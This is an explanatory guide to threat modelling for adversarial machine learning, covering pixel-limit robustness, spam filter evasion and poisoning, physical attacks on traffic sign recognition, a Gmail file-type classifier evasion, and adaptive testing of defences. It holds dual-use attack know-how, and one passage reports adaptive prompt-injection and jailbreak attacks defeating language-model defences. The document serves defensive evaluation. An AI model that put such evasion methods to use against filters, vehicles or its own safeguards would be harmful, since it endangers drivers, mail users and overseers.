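An Lp ball around the original image contains every image whose difference from it has an Lp norm of at most some limit ε. Suppose an attacker adds 3, −4 and 0 to three values in an image. The L2 norm of this change is √(9 + 16 + 0), or 5. The L∞ norm is the size of the largest change, here 4, and L0 is the number of values changed, here 2. A common limit is an L∞ norm of 8. The attacker can then alter every value in the image, but none by more than 8, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

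Researchers adopted this limit partly because it lets them reuse existing labels. To count a model's errors on altered images, they need the right answer for each one, and an attacker can produce endless images that nobody has labelled. If the change is small enough, the picture still shows the same thing, so the original label still applies. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, called this setup a "toy game", useful for basic research because it is clear and difficult, but not relevant for most practical purposes.

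A precise limit also makes claims testable. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that without a threat model, there may be no experiment that could disprove a defence's claims. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) adds that a computer can check the distance between two images, but nobody can formally specify when they mean the same thing to a person. For some models, software can prove that no change within the ball will alter the answer for a given image. The proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they stay within the ball.

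Even this narrow problem remains hard. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares defended models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The models labelled 82% to 94% of unaltered images correctly, but only 27% to 64% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8. They were also 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than undefended models of the same design.

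Distance in pixel values is a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel changes every value by 255, about 32 times the common limit, but a viewer sees the same stripes.

A defence built for one limit may also give no protection outside it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues tested this in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, using what was then the best defended model for reading handwritten digits. When they changed only the background, leaving the digits readable, the model's accuracy fell to zero. They also drew a line across each image at a random angle, using no knowledge of the model, and typically needed only six tries to cause an error.

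Carlini and colleagues accept that the pixel limit doesn't match real threats, but argue that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defended models, describes resistance to small pixel changes as necessary but not sufficient. This argument works when the real attacker can make any change within the limit, as someone who uploads an image file can. A person with a sticker can't adjust each pixel separately, and a faint pattern may disappear with distance. A model that reads signs could therefore fail the pixel test and still resist every sticker attack.

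### Limits on spammers and sign attackers

The table compares the pixel limit with the limits in the two cases.

| | Pixel limit | Spam | Altered sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can change | Every pixel value | The message, but not the records that receiving servers add | The sign's surface, but not the camera or the background |
| How far | By at most ε | As far as they like, if the recipient still gets the offer and can respond | As far as they like, if the effect survives distance, angle and weather |
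| Whether people may notice | Supposedly not | Yes | Often yes |
| Number of tries | As many as the computer can run | Up to millions | One for each passing car |
| Cost of a try | Computing time | A fraction of a cent | Almost nothing per car once the sticker is up |

The pixel limit applies to an attacker who starts from a particular image and has to stay close to it. Spammers have no such starting point. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of advertisements that senders draw from scratch as images to hide the text from filters. Such an advertisement can sell something even if it looks strange.

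Stickers can also be conspicuous, like the black and white blocks in the best-known stop sign experiment.

### From features to real objects

An attack that someone has calculated on a model's inputs is useless until they make an object that produces those inputs. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the feature space, which contains the numbers a model processes, from the problem space, which contains the real emails, programs or signs. If φ is the procedure that turns a real object z into features x, then φ(z) = x. A search in the feature space finds a change δ that fools the model. The attacker then needs a real object z′ for which

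φ(z′) = x + δ

Sometimes no such object exists. For example, a search might call for an email that contains no links and also links to a well-known bank. In other cases the object exists but brings unwanted changes, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. Suppose a filter gives "meeting" a weight of −6 and "free" a weight of +3. If a spammer works "meeting" into an email with the natural sentence "Are you free for the meeting?", the score falls by 3 instead of 6.

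They recommend that anyone designing an attack on real objects state four constraints. The table applies these to the two cases.

| Constraint | Spam | Altered sign |
|---|---|---|
| Available changes | Any text and formatting | Tape, print or light on the sign |
| Meaning to preserve | The offer and a way to respond | For an attack on cars alone, what the sign tells people |
| Plausibility to a person | Good enough that some recipients respond | Good enough that nobody removes the sticker |
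| Survival of processing | The filter may delete invisible characters | The camera adjusts exposure and the software resizes the image |

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their approach on malicious Android apps, using a collection of 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. They transplanted code automatically to produce versions that evaded both a leading detector and a strengthened form of it, usually within minutes per app. An earlier attack only added entries to the file in which an app declares its permissions, and a program could remove those entries by checking which permissions the app used. The earlier attack also capped the number of features it changed. Such a cap matters less to a real attacker, who can change as much code as they like if the app still does its job.

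For a sign, φ includes the light, the camera and everything between them. Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020), in *SLAP*, measured part of φ before attacking stop signs with a projector. They shone 27 colours onto the sign, recorded what a camera captured, and trained a small network to predict the result for any other colour. Most colours came out reddish because the sign is red. They could then search for patterns that the projector could produce.

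### Five kinds of attacker action

Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by what they are free to submit.

| Kind of action | What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, with changes that nobody can detect | No compelling example found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, cropped to avoid detection |
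| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that has to fool a face recognition camera without alerting guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that delivers the required content | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | A fake face used to unlock a stolen phone |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" reports that most of the defence papers it reviewed assumed the attacker's change to an input had to be close to indistinguishable, but it found no real product or service whose attackers would need such a change. People watching an illegal stream, for instance, want it to evade detection and will put up with an odd border around the picture.

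An altered sign can belong to different classes depending on the attacker's goal. If the attacker must avoid making a driver suspicious, the sign has to look genuine or harmlessly damaged. If the target is a driverless car on an empty road, the attacker can do anything to the sign.

Gilmer and colleagues also describe an attacker who submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. At the accuracies in *VanillaBench*, this would take about 17 tries on average against a model that is right 94% of the time, and about 6 against one that is right 82% of the time. A defence that lowers accuracy on unmodified inputs therefore helps this attacker. In one comparison they reproduce between a defended and an undefended model, the defended model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

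### The stop sign objection

Gilmer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the stop sign. Someone who wants cars to overlook it can put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. These attacks take no knowledge of machine learning, and they work from every angle and in any light. Signs also fall over in the wind, so makers of self-driving cars already have to deal with missing ones.

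In tests on four commercial cars by Wang and colleagues, 28 of 30 combinations failed. This strengthens the objection, because a bag over the sign would have hidden it from all four cars' cameras.

One argument for using stickers instead of removing the sign is that they give the attacker deniability and may stay up longer. Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable attack can have both advantages. Suppose the authorities replace a missing sign after one day but leave one with stickers up for 30 days. The stickers make more cars miss the sign than removing it would if they fool more than one passing car in 30, or 3.3%. But a pattern that fools only one car model can exceed that rate only if that model makes up more than 3.3% of traffic. Stickers also leave physical evidence, a point *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* makes about stickers placed on roads to confuse lane-following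 systems.

A weaker reply is that sticker attacks scale. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) describes stickers that go in the same place on every sign, so the attacker doesn't have to design a new pattern for each. But somebody still has to visit every sign, and they could put a bag over it instead. The commercial tests also give little reason to expect one pattern to work widely.

Remote and temporary attacks are harder to dismiss than patches, which Lovisotto and colleagues agree are equivalent to removing or covering the sign. A projector can target one vehicle from a distance and leave no trace. In favourable light, their projector hid a stop sign from a detector in more than 99% of frames. If a car has 20 independent chances to detect the sign, as in the earlier calculation, that rate would hide the sign on 82% of drives, even if the car stores the signs it detects.

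Daylight is the main obstacle to projector attacks. A 2,000-lumen projector adds about 2,000 lux (a measure of the light reaching a surface) to one square metre, while a sunny day provides about 18,000. Daylight also limits infrared attacks. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) shone invisible patterns onto signs with equipment that cost less than $50 and took tens of seconds to set up. The patterns worked only in light of up to about 1,100 lux, far below the 25,000 to 30,000 lux at which Wang and colleagues tested commercial cars.

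Like the earlier infrared experiments, these did not test a car on sale. A small device can also be less effective at close range. Kühr and colleagues built a portable version of their infrared fan, 15 centimetres across, which someone has to attach to the sign beforehand. It disguised a speed limit sign in 37% to 100% of frames at 10 metres but in at most 13% at 5 metres, so a car that remembers signs could benefit from the closer view.

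Finally, some attackers want to harm only machines, or to make them do something that removing a sign can't. For example, removing a stop sign will not make a car brake on an open road. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes an earlier study in which a stop sign, shown for a split second in a digital billboard advertisement, made a Tesla on Autopilot stop in the middle of the road. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report*, such images had to appear for only 0.42 seconds to affect the Tesla and 0.125 seconds to affect a Mobileye system. The threat model in *MobilBye* (2019), in which a drone projects false signs, covers attacks on one victim or many.

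This reply has the best support from commercial systems of the four, because the Tesla reacted to a false sign and the patterns that Ma and colleagues designed worked on two car brands. The objection remains strong for daytime stickers that hide signs, but is much weaker for false signs. Even to use a false sign, an attacker may not need machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues found many shops selling T-shirts printed with speed limit signs, and *bAdvertisement* reports that a Tesla slowed to a stop after mistaking a Burger King sign for a stop sign.

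### Access to training data

When Nelson, Barreno and colleagues poisoned SpamBayes by sending it mail to learn from, they assumed an organisation that retrained the filter periodically, such as weekly. They also assumed that the attacker could write any message body but not choose the headers, and that the organisation would always label the attack messages as spam. The labelling restriction is realistic because the messages are spam.

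The attack messages contained tens of thousands of ordinary words, to make the filter more likely to classify legitimate mail as spam. The researchers used a public collection of 92,189 emails and compared two word lists, an English dictionary of 98,568 words and the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an online discussion network. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages in a training set of about 10,000, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

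The 1% share understates the attacker's access because the attack messages were very long. At 2% of messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail, or about 86% of the total. At 1%, it would still contain roughly three-quarters of the tokens. A threat model that limits the attacker to 1% of training messages should therefore also limit their length.

An attacker who wants to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, can use far fewer words. The researchers chose 20 legitimate emails as targets and sent 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker had a 30% chance of guessing each word in a target, the filter's verdict changed for 12 of the 20 targets (60%). The exact rate is uncertain because the sample is small.

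One of the two defences Nelson and colleagues tried, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures each new message's effect on the filter before allowing it into the training data. It trains small filters with and without the message, compares their accuracy on 50 other emails, and repeats this five times. Every attack message based on a word list reduced the number of legitimate emails classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. RONI therefore caught all of these attack messages without rejecting any ordinary spam. It couldn't identify attack messages aimed at one future email, because their effect doesn't show up on mail already collected.

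The other defence adjusts the filter's thresholds. Poisoning raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail alike, so the order of the scores may still be useful. The program trains a filter on half of the mail and uses the other half to choose new thresholds. Under attack, this filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam. But even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training set, it labelled almost all spam "unsure", so users would have had to sort out the spam themselves.

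### Listing the allowed actions

A designer can write the set of allowed changes in five steps:

1. List every way to reach the attacker's goal, including those that need no machine learning, and put the cheapest first.
2. Give each action a limit that someone can check, such as a number of messages, a size or a light level.
3. Give a reason for the limit, based on the attacker's budget, equipment or goal. Other researchers' use of the same limit is not a reason.
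4. Check that someone could make the real object and that it would survive processing.
5. State which actions the attacker can combine.

The table shows possible entries, roughly in order of cost within each case. The numbers for spam and the one-day limit are invented.

| Action | Needs machine learning? | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spam** | | | |
| Send unchanged spam from new addresses | No | 1 million messages a day | The sender's budget |
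| Add, misspell or hide words | No | The recipient can still read the offer and respond | The sender earns nothing without a response |
| Send mail for the filter to learn from | No | 1% of training messages, with at most 5,000 words each | The sender's share of incoming mail and the provider's cap on length |
| Search for the best words with test accounts | Usually | 5,000 tests a day | 50 accounts with 100 messages each |
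| **Traffic signs** | | | |
| Cover or remove a sign | No | One day | Somebody reports and replaces it |
| Display a copy of a real sign | No | Anything a person can carry or wear | The attacker works alone |
| Add tape or a printed pattern | Not always | The sign's surface, in printable colours | The attacker can't alter the background |
| Project visible light | Not always | Dusk or night | An ordinary projector is too weak in sunlight |
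| Project infrared patterns | Yes | 1,100 lux, and only cameras without an infrared filter | The brightest conditions in which the equipment has worked |

Some of these limits depend on equipment that attackers can replace. Zimmer and colleagues first used a 5-watt infrared lamp, which worked in ambient light of up to 300 lux. A 12-watt lamp raised that limit to 1,100 lux. The entry should name the equipment so that a later reader can tell when the limit is out of date.

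A cheap action belongs on the list even if no improvement to the model could stop it. A better sign reader can't read a stop sign covered by a bag, but a map that records the sign may solve the problem. If the designer leaves the bag off the list, the team may spend its whole budget defending against stickers while the car still drives through any junction where the sign is missing.

A defence may stop each action on its own but fail when an attacker combines two. A spammer can misspell the suspicious words and add innocent ones in the same message. In the earlier example, splitting one suspicious word reduced the odds of spam from 1,000-to-1 to 50-to-1, and adding two innocent words would then reduce them to about 3-to-1. Either change alone would have left the message above the 9-to-1 threshold, but both together would get it past the filter.

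## Writing the threat model down and testing the system against it

A finished threat model can fit on one page. It needs to state the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, a measure of success that testers can apply, the reasons for leaving out any attacks, and a date for revising it. Testers start with no attacker and work up to one who knows about every defence.

### Two completed threat models

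The mail provider and car maker in this table are hypothetical.

| Entry | Mail provider's filter | Car maker's sign recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Inboxes without spam, and delivery of legitimate mail | The right response to stop signs and speed limits on every drive |
| Attacker | A bulk sender of loan offers who uses a reputable marketing platform | One person with a printer and a free weekend |
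| Goal | Get more than 200 of every 100,000 messages into inboxes, with the offer readable | Make any passing car of this model act on a false sign or miss a stop sign |
| Knowledge | The filter's general design, and which test messages arrive, but no scores or parameters | Everything, including the parameters and the car's memory for signs |
| Capability | Any text, formatting or invisible characters; new domains; 2.4 million messages and 5,000 tests a day | Tape or print on a sign; a printed pattern anywhere a person can put it; projected light at dusk or night |
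| Cost | $80 per million messages and $1 per test account | Printing and a weekend's work, or more with a projector |
| Excluded attacks | Attacks that use the filter's parameters, because the provider keeps them secret and retrains weekly. Poisoning that blocks real mail, because a loan seller gains nothing from it | False lidar readings, because this system uses only a camera and a map. Covered or missing signs, because only the map can help, and it has its own threat model |
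| Measure of success | Share of the sender's messages delivered after all filtering, reported with the share of legitimate mail blocked | Share of whole drives with a wrong response, at each speed and light level, compared with unaltered signs |
| Next review | 1 March 2027 | 1 December 2027 |

The attacker in the mail provider's threat model resembles the sender behind the loan offers of 2026. The limit of 200 messages in 100,000 and the price of sending come from the 2008 pharmacy campaign, so the provider should replace them once it knows how much loan offers cost to send and how much they earn. The number of tests and the price of an account are invented, as before.

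The car maker has no known attacker to study, so its entry is an assumption. An attacker with only a weekend to spend couldn't extract the parameters from a car, but the car may be in use for ten years, and if an expert published them in that time, the attacker could download them. The attacker's goal includes creating false signs because this has worked better on commercial cars than trying to hide real ones.

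The exclusion most likely to be wrong is the one for attacks that use the filter's parameters. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* describes a similar weakness in Gmail. To save computing time, Gmail identified the type of each attachment and sent it to a scanner for that type. One of the tools it used to identify types was Magika, a neural network that Google had released publicly with the same parameters Gmail used. Anyone could therefore prepare a white-box attack on this step without access to the scanners. Before relying on secrecy, the provider should check every model that handles a message.

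### The unattacked system and the cheapest attack

Testers first measure how often the system fails on ordinary inputs, so that they don't mistake those failures for successful attacks. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang and colleagues drove each car three times past each unaltered sign it supported, and the cars displayed the signs correctly every time. But three correct drives rule out little. A car that misses a sign with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n drives without a miss, so even a car that misses 63% of the time has a 5% chance of getting all three right. With 300 drives, a car that misses about 1% of the time has that same chance.

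These tests should cover the conditions in the threat model. If the attacker in the car maker's threat model uses a projector at dusk, testers also need to drive past unaltered signs at dusk. The mail provider has to count blocked legitimate messages as well as missed spam. Carlini and colleagues note that when attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack are not very harmful, any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs may be unacceptable.

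Testing on ordinary inputs can't replace testing with attacks, however many inputs are used. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker searches for one deliberately.

The next step is to try the easiest attack on the list. For the mail provider, this is unchanged spam from a new domain, and for the car maker, it is a copy of a real speed limit sign on a T-shirt or the back of a van. If either attack achieves its goal, the system has failed, and developers should address that failure before anyone spends weeks optimising a pattern. The result is also a baseline for later tests, because a sophisticated attack that does worse than the simple one is either not worth an attacker's time or contains a mistake.

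The easiest attack sometimes does use machine learning. Hiding a malicious file's behaviour from a specialised scanner is laborious. The Gmail researchers found it easier to change a few bytes so that Magika misidentified the file's type and sent it to the wrong scanner. Testers therefore have to estimate how much effort it would take to attack each component, including those that don't make the final decision.

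### Raising the attacker's strength

Testers then repeat the attack with more words, a larger sticker or brighter light. A security evaluation curve plots the system's performance against the strength of the attack. The table gives the points of two such curves for a good-word attack. The figures are invented, and both filters block the same share of legitimate mail.

| Innocent words added | Filter A: spam delivered per 100,000 | Filter B: spam delivered per 100,000 |
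|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 120 |
| 5 | 150 | 140 |
| 10 | 900 | 180 |
| 20 | 12,000 | 400 |
| 40 | 70,000 | 3,000 |

Without an attack, filter A lets through less than half as much spam as filter B. But filter A exceeds the limit of 200 at between 5 and 10 added words, while filter B exceeds it at between 10 and 20. If recipients stop responding to offers with more than 10 extra words, only filter B meets the provider's requirement.

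Testing a defence at only one attack strength can make it look better than it is. Biggio and Roli report how well a robot recognised 28 kinds of household object as the changes to its images grew larger. One version rejected images that looked too different from its training examples. This helped against small changes but caused some extra mistakes on unaltered images. With larger changes, this version could no longer distinguish the altered images from real examples of the wrong object, although people could still see what the images showed.

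The Gmail researchers plotted the attack success rate against the number of changed bytes. With full knowledge of Magika, they could fool it in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes, while keeping the files usable. They then tested what would happen if Google trained a new copy and kept its parameters secret. Attacks built on one surrogate model and limited to 10 changed bytes succeeded 35% of the time. Training more surrogates raised the success rate almost to that of a direct attack, so retraining alone was a weak defence. Against the defence Google eventually deployed, even an attacker with large resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

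That last result assumes that the attacker doesn't have the new parameters, so the improvement partly depends on secrecy. The researchers also acknowledge that someone writing a malicious file has no particular reason to limit the number of bytes they change. The number of bytes is still useful for comparing defences, but the 50-byte figure doesn't show how difficult an attack would be.

The shape of a curve can also reveal a faulty test. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker's success rate should never fall when the attacker is allowed to change more, and that an attacker with no limit should always succeed. In a spam test, such an attacker could replace the whole message with a legitimate one that the filter had already delivered. If the attack program still can't get a message through, the program is faulty.

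### Attacking the defence

A defence may look strong only because nobody has tried an attack designed for it. Biggio and Roli report that Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files in 2013. Only 0.025% of the files evaded it in their most aggressive attack, and they suggested that the model's complexity made it robust. But the attack suited simpler, linear models. Other researchers used the gradients of more complex models to design attacks and found that these models were vulnerable too. Šrndić and Laskov later confirmed this for PDF detectors.

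Defences can also make gradients useless without removing the errors that an attacker wants to cause, an effect called gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the model processes the image. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so a tiny change has no effect, the gradient is zero, and a program that follows the gradient stops. But a value of 105 becomes 112, so larger changes still reach the model, and the right combination of them can fool it. An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, then test the result on the complete system.

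Carlini and colleagues recommend that developers, once they have specified a defence, switch sides and try as hard as possible to break it. The procedure has four main steps:

1. Give the attacker the complete defence, including any step that cleans or rejects inputs.
2. Ask why existing attacks fail against it, and change them to remove that obstacle.
3. Add attacks of different kinds, including ones that use no gradients and ones built on a surrogate.
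4. Check that the attacks work on a version of the system without the defence.

Wang and colleagues did this kind of check before testing commercial cars. They had to rebuild three published attacks from the papers, so they compared their versions with the originals under the same conditions. Two had nearly the same success rate as the originals, and the third had a higher one (84.5% compared with 60.5%). Poor copying is therefore unlikely to explain why attacks failed on the cars.

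The results can also reveal gradient masking. An attacker with full knowledge can do everything an attacker with less knowledge can, so a white-box attack should succeed at least as often as a black-box one. If it succeeds less often, the defence is probably hiding the gradients. Testers can also double the number of search steps. If the success rate rises, the original search stopped too early.

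Testers should combine attacks before calculating the success rate, because a real attacker can choose a different one for each input. With s(a, x) equal to 1 if attack a works on input x and 0 otherwise, the success rate over N inputs is

(1/N) Σ max over a of s(a, x)

Suppose one attack gets 30 of 100 spam messages past a filter and another gets a different 30 past it. The filter's failure rate against a sender who can use both is 60%, but a report that lists the two attacks separately makes it look like 30%.

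Even researchers who knew this advice have overestimated their defences. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), a 2018 study found that seven of nine defences from one conference relied on masked gradients. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single method broke all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully automate this kind of test.

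Recent defences for language models have done no better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined 12 defences against prompt injection and against requests designed to make a model break its rules. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, often using fixed collections of old attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. This shows that the original tests could not support the developers' claims. It does not establish how many ordinary attackers would succeed, because the researchers allowed the attacker a great deal of computing power.

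In *TriShieldRAG* (2026), an attacker who had simply read the specification defeated a defence for language models that look up documents. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks got past leading defences that process an image model's outputs, and that researchers have hardly studied adaptive attacks by people who can't see inside the model. This gap matters for the mail provider, whose attacker can't see inside the spam filter.

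Some defences still work, but they have drawbacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* names adversarial training, in which developers train the model on altered inputs. It remains effective, but it scales poorly to large models and doesn't protect against kinds of change outside its threat model. Other methods come with mathematical guarantees, but usually only for very small changes to the input.

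In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences against printed patches that hide pedestrians from detectors. Adaptive attacks easily got past some of them, while a defence called PAD held up well. But PAD took about 30 seconds per image, during which a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 300 metres. The researchers attributed PAD's resistance to a complex model that makes gradients hard to use. Carlini and colleagues' warning applies here, since a better search might still succeed. Two other defences, Zmask and Jedi, held up for a more convincing reason. They look for properties that a patch needs to work, so an attacker who removes those properties also weakens the patch.

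The mail provider's adaptive test uses a sender who knows that the filter deletes invisible characters and analyses an image of the message, and who might reword the offer instead. The car maker's test uses a pattern designed for the distances at which earlier patterns failed, because the car stores any sign it detects.

### Counting success for the whole system

A component's score can be misleading even when the test is adaptive. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, the defence that located patches most accurately was not the best at restoring pedestrian detection. A car maker that chose a defence by how well it finds stickers could likewise miss the one that best restores sign recognition.

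Tests on traffic signs have to count errors over a whole drive. Wang and colleagues printed a stop sign altered with RP2, the method behind the best-known sticker experiment, and measured how often the sign fooled its target detector.

| Distance to the sign | Frames in which the detector missed it |
|---|---|
| 25–30 metres | 100% |
| 20–25 metres | 99.9% |
| 15–20 metres | 65.4% |
| 10–15 metres | 23.8% |
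| 5–10 metres | 10.0% |
| 0–5 metres | 41.8% |

The average is 56.8%. To estimate success against a car that remembers signs, the researchers multiplied the rates for the n segments, after raising each to a power:

f₁ᵏ × f₂ᵏ × … × fₙᵏ, where k = d / (n × v × t)

Here d is the total distance, v the speed and t the time the car needs to store a sign, so k is the number of chances to store the sign in each segment. At 30 mph, a car that needs one second has about 0.37 chances per segment, and the attack succeeds on about 15% of drives. If the car needs only 0.2 seconds, the success rate is below 0.01%. Wang and colleagues didn't know the exact value of t for commercial cars, so they averaged over a range of times and speeds and got 6.6%. A car maker knows t for its own system, so it can calculate the success rate directly and then check it with real drives.

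The Gmail researchers also tested their attack on the whole system. Gmail had other checks, some of which used a file's name to block it or choose a scanner, so fooling Magika was not enough. After getting around those checks, they delivered a malicious PDF to a second account of their own. This proved that the attack was possible, but one file is not enough to estimate how often it would work, and their 90% figure applies only to Magika.

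Microsoft's figures for the 2026 loan campaign give only a rough bound for a complete mail filter. If other layers flagged more than 99% of the 2.37 million messages on the busiest day, fewer than about 23,700 depended on the filter catching the invisible character. The true remainder could have been larger, because the 99% figure is not specific to that day. Microsoft didn't publish how many messages were delivered. The rule for the character, or another check, could have stopped any of the remaining messages. Microsoft also didn't say what happened to flagged messages, some of which could have reached a junk folder or even an inbox.

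Even as a general measure, "more than 99%" is too imprecise for the threat model in the table. A filter that misses 1% of spam lets through 1,000 messages in 100,000, five times the limit of 200, while one that misses 0.1% lets through 100 and passes. The provider has to count the messages that reach inboxes, for example by sending copies of current spam to test accounts and checking where they arrive.

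### Standards, catalogues and software methods

Car makers already have to analyse threats. ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles from first concept to decommissioning, is built around a method called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). According to the software company itemis, a team identifies what needs protection, describes possible threats, rates the damage and feasibility of each, and uses the ratings to rank its security measures. The method also lets the team compare altered signs with other threats to the car, such as tampering with its software updates.

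The standard gives little guidance on testing a model for errors and, according to ISO/SAE (2021), does not prescribe specific technology or solutions. A team could rate a sticker attack as feasible and dangerous without measuring how often it works or agreeing on an acceptable rate. Eaton's *ISO/SAE 21434 2nd edition* (2025), a set of slides on the planned revision, lists more guidance and at least two examples of threat analysis. Work was due to start in 2026 and take more than three years, so car makers can't wait for the revision.

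UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which sets cybersecurity rules for approving vehicles, makes threat analysis a legal requirement. Itemis' *UNECE R155* explains that a maker needs an audited system for managing security risks before it can get a new type of vehicle approved in the European Union. The Italian Type Approval Authority (2022) has separate procedures for auditing the maker and for testing the vehicle type. The audit adds outside scrutiny and a duty to keep managing risks after the cars are sold.

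But an audit of the process won't lead to tests with altered signs unless someone has listed such signs as a threat. An amendment to UN R155 adopted in June 2023 improved the regulation's explanations and examples of spoofing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023). A false sign is arguably a kind of spoofing, since it feeds the car false information. Even if an approval authority accepts that reading, the maker still needs its own measure of how many drives may go wrong.

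MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American non-profit MITRE. It groups attackers' methods by purpose and describes both real incidents and researchers' demonstrations, including the attack on Proofpoint's email scores. A designer can use it to find methods missing from a threat model and to support the model's entries with recorded cases. It can't show how often an attack would succeed against a particular filter or car, and a method's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence that nobody uses it.

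General software threat modelling helps with the parts of a system around the model. In Microsoft's STRIDE method, for example, a team draws a diagram of how data moves through a system and looks for six kinds of threat, including tampering and information disclosure. A team that included returned mail in its diagram could have noticed that Proofpoint's scores were reaching outsiders. Model errors are easier to miss with this method, because a model that misreads a sign with a sticker on it is still running the code its developers wrote. The team has to include the sign in the diagram as an input that strangers can alter.

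### Review triggers and common failures

The mail provider reviews its threat model every three months because senders change methods within a single season. The car maker's yearly review reflects the slower pace of changes to vehicles. Some events should prompt an earlier review:

- **A sudden change in what the system receives.** One example is the overnight surge in invisible characters that Microsoft detected.
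- **A change to the defence.** *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) explains that a modified defence needs a new adaptive attack, because the old one targeted a different system.
- **A leak or a public release.** If anyone outside the company gets the parameters or scores, the entry for knowledge is out of date.
- **A newly discovered weakness.** Under ISO/SAE 21434, a published flaw in a component means reassessing the original decision about its risk. A research paper on a new kind of sticker should have the same effect, even if no database of software flaws lists it.
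- **Better equipment.** A brighter projector or infrared lamp can make an attack work in conditions that the threat model had ruled out.

A provider should not close a review just because an old signal disappears, since the senders of the loan offers carried on after largely dropping the invisible character.

The table lists common failures and how to recognise them.

| Failure | Symptom | Remedy |
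|---|---|---|
| Nobody revises the threat model | The review date has passed, or current attacks use methods that are not on the list | Name a person responsible for the review and compare the list with recent attacks |
| Testers count success per image | The report gives one percentage, with no speed, distance or number of drives | Count whole drives, and report results by distance as well |
| Testers use only old attacks on a defence | The success rate is near zero, and every attack is older than the defence | Have someone design an attack with full knowledge of the defence |
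| Someone excludes a threat without a reason | The entry says only "out of scope" or "unlikely" | Write down the reason and the evidence that would reverse the decision |
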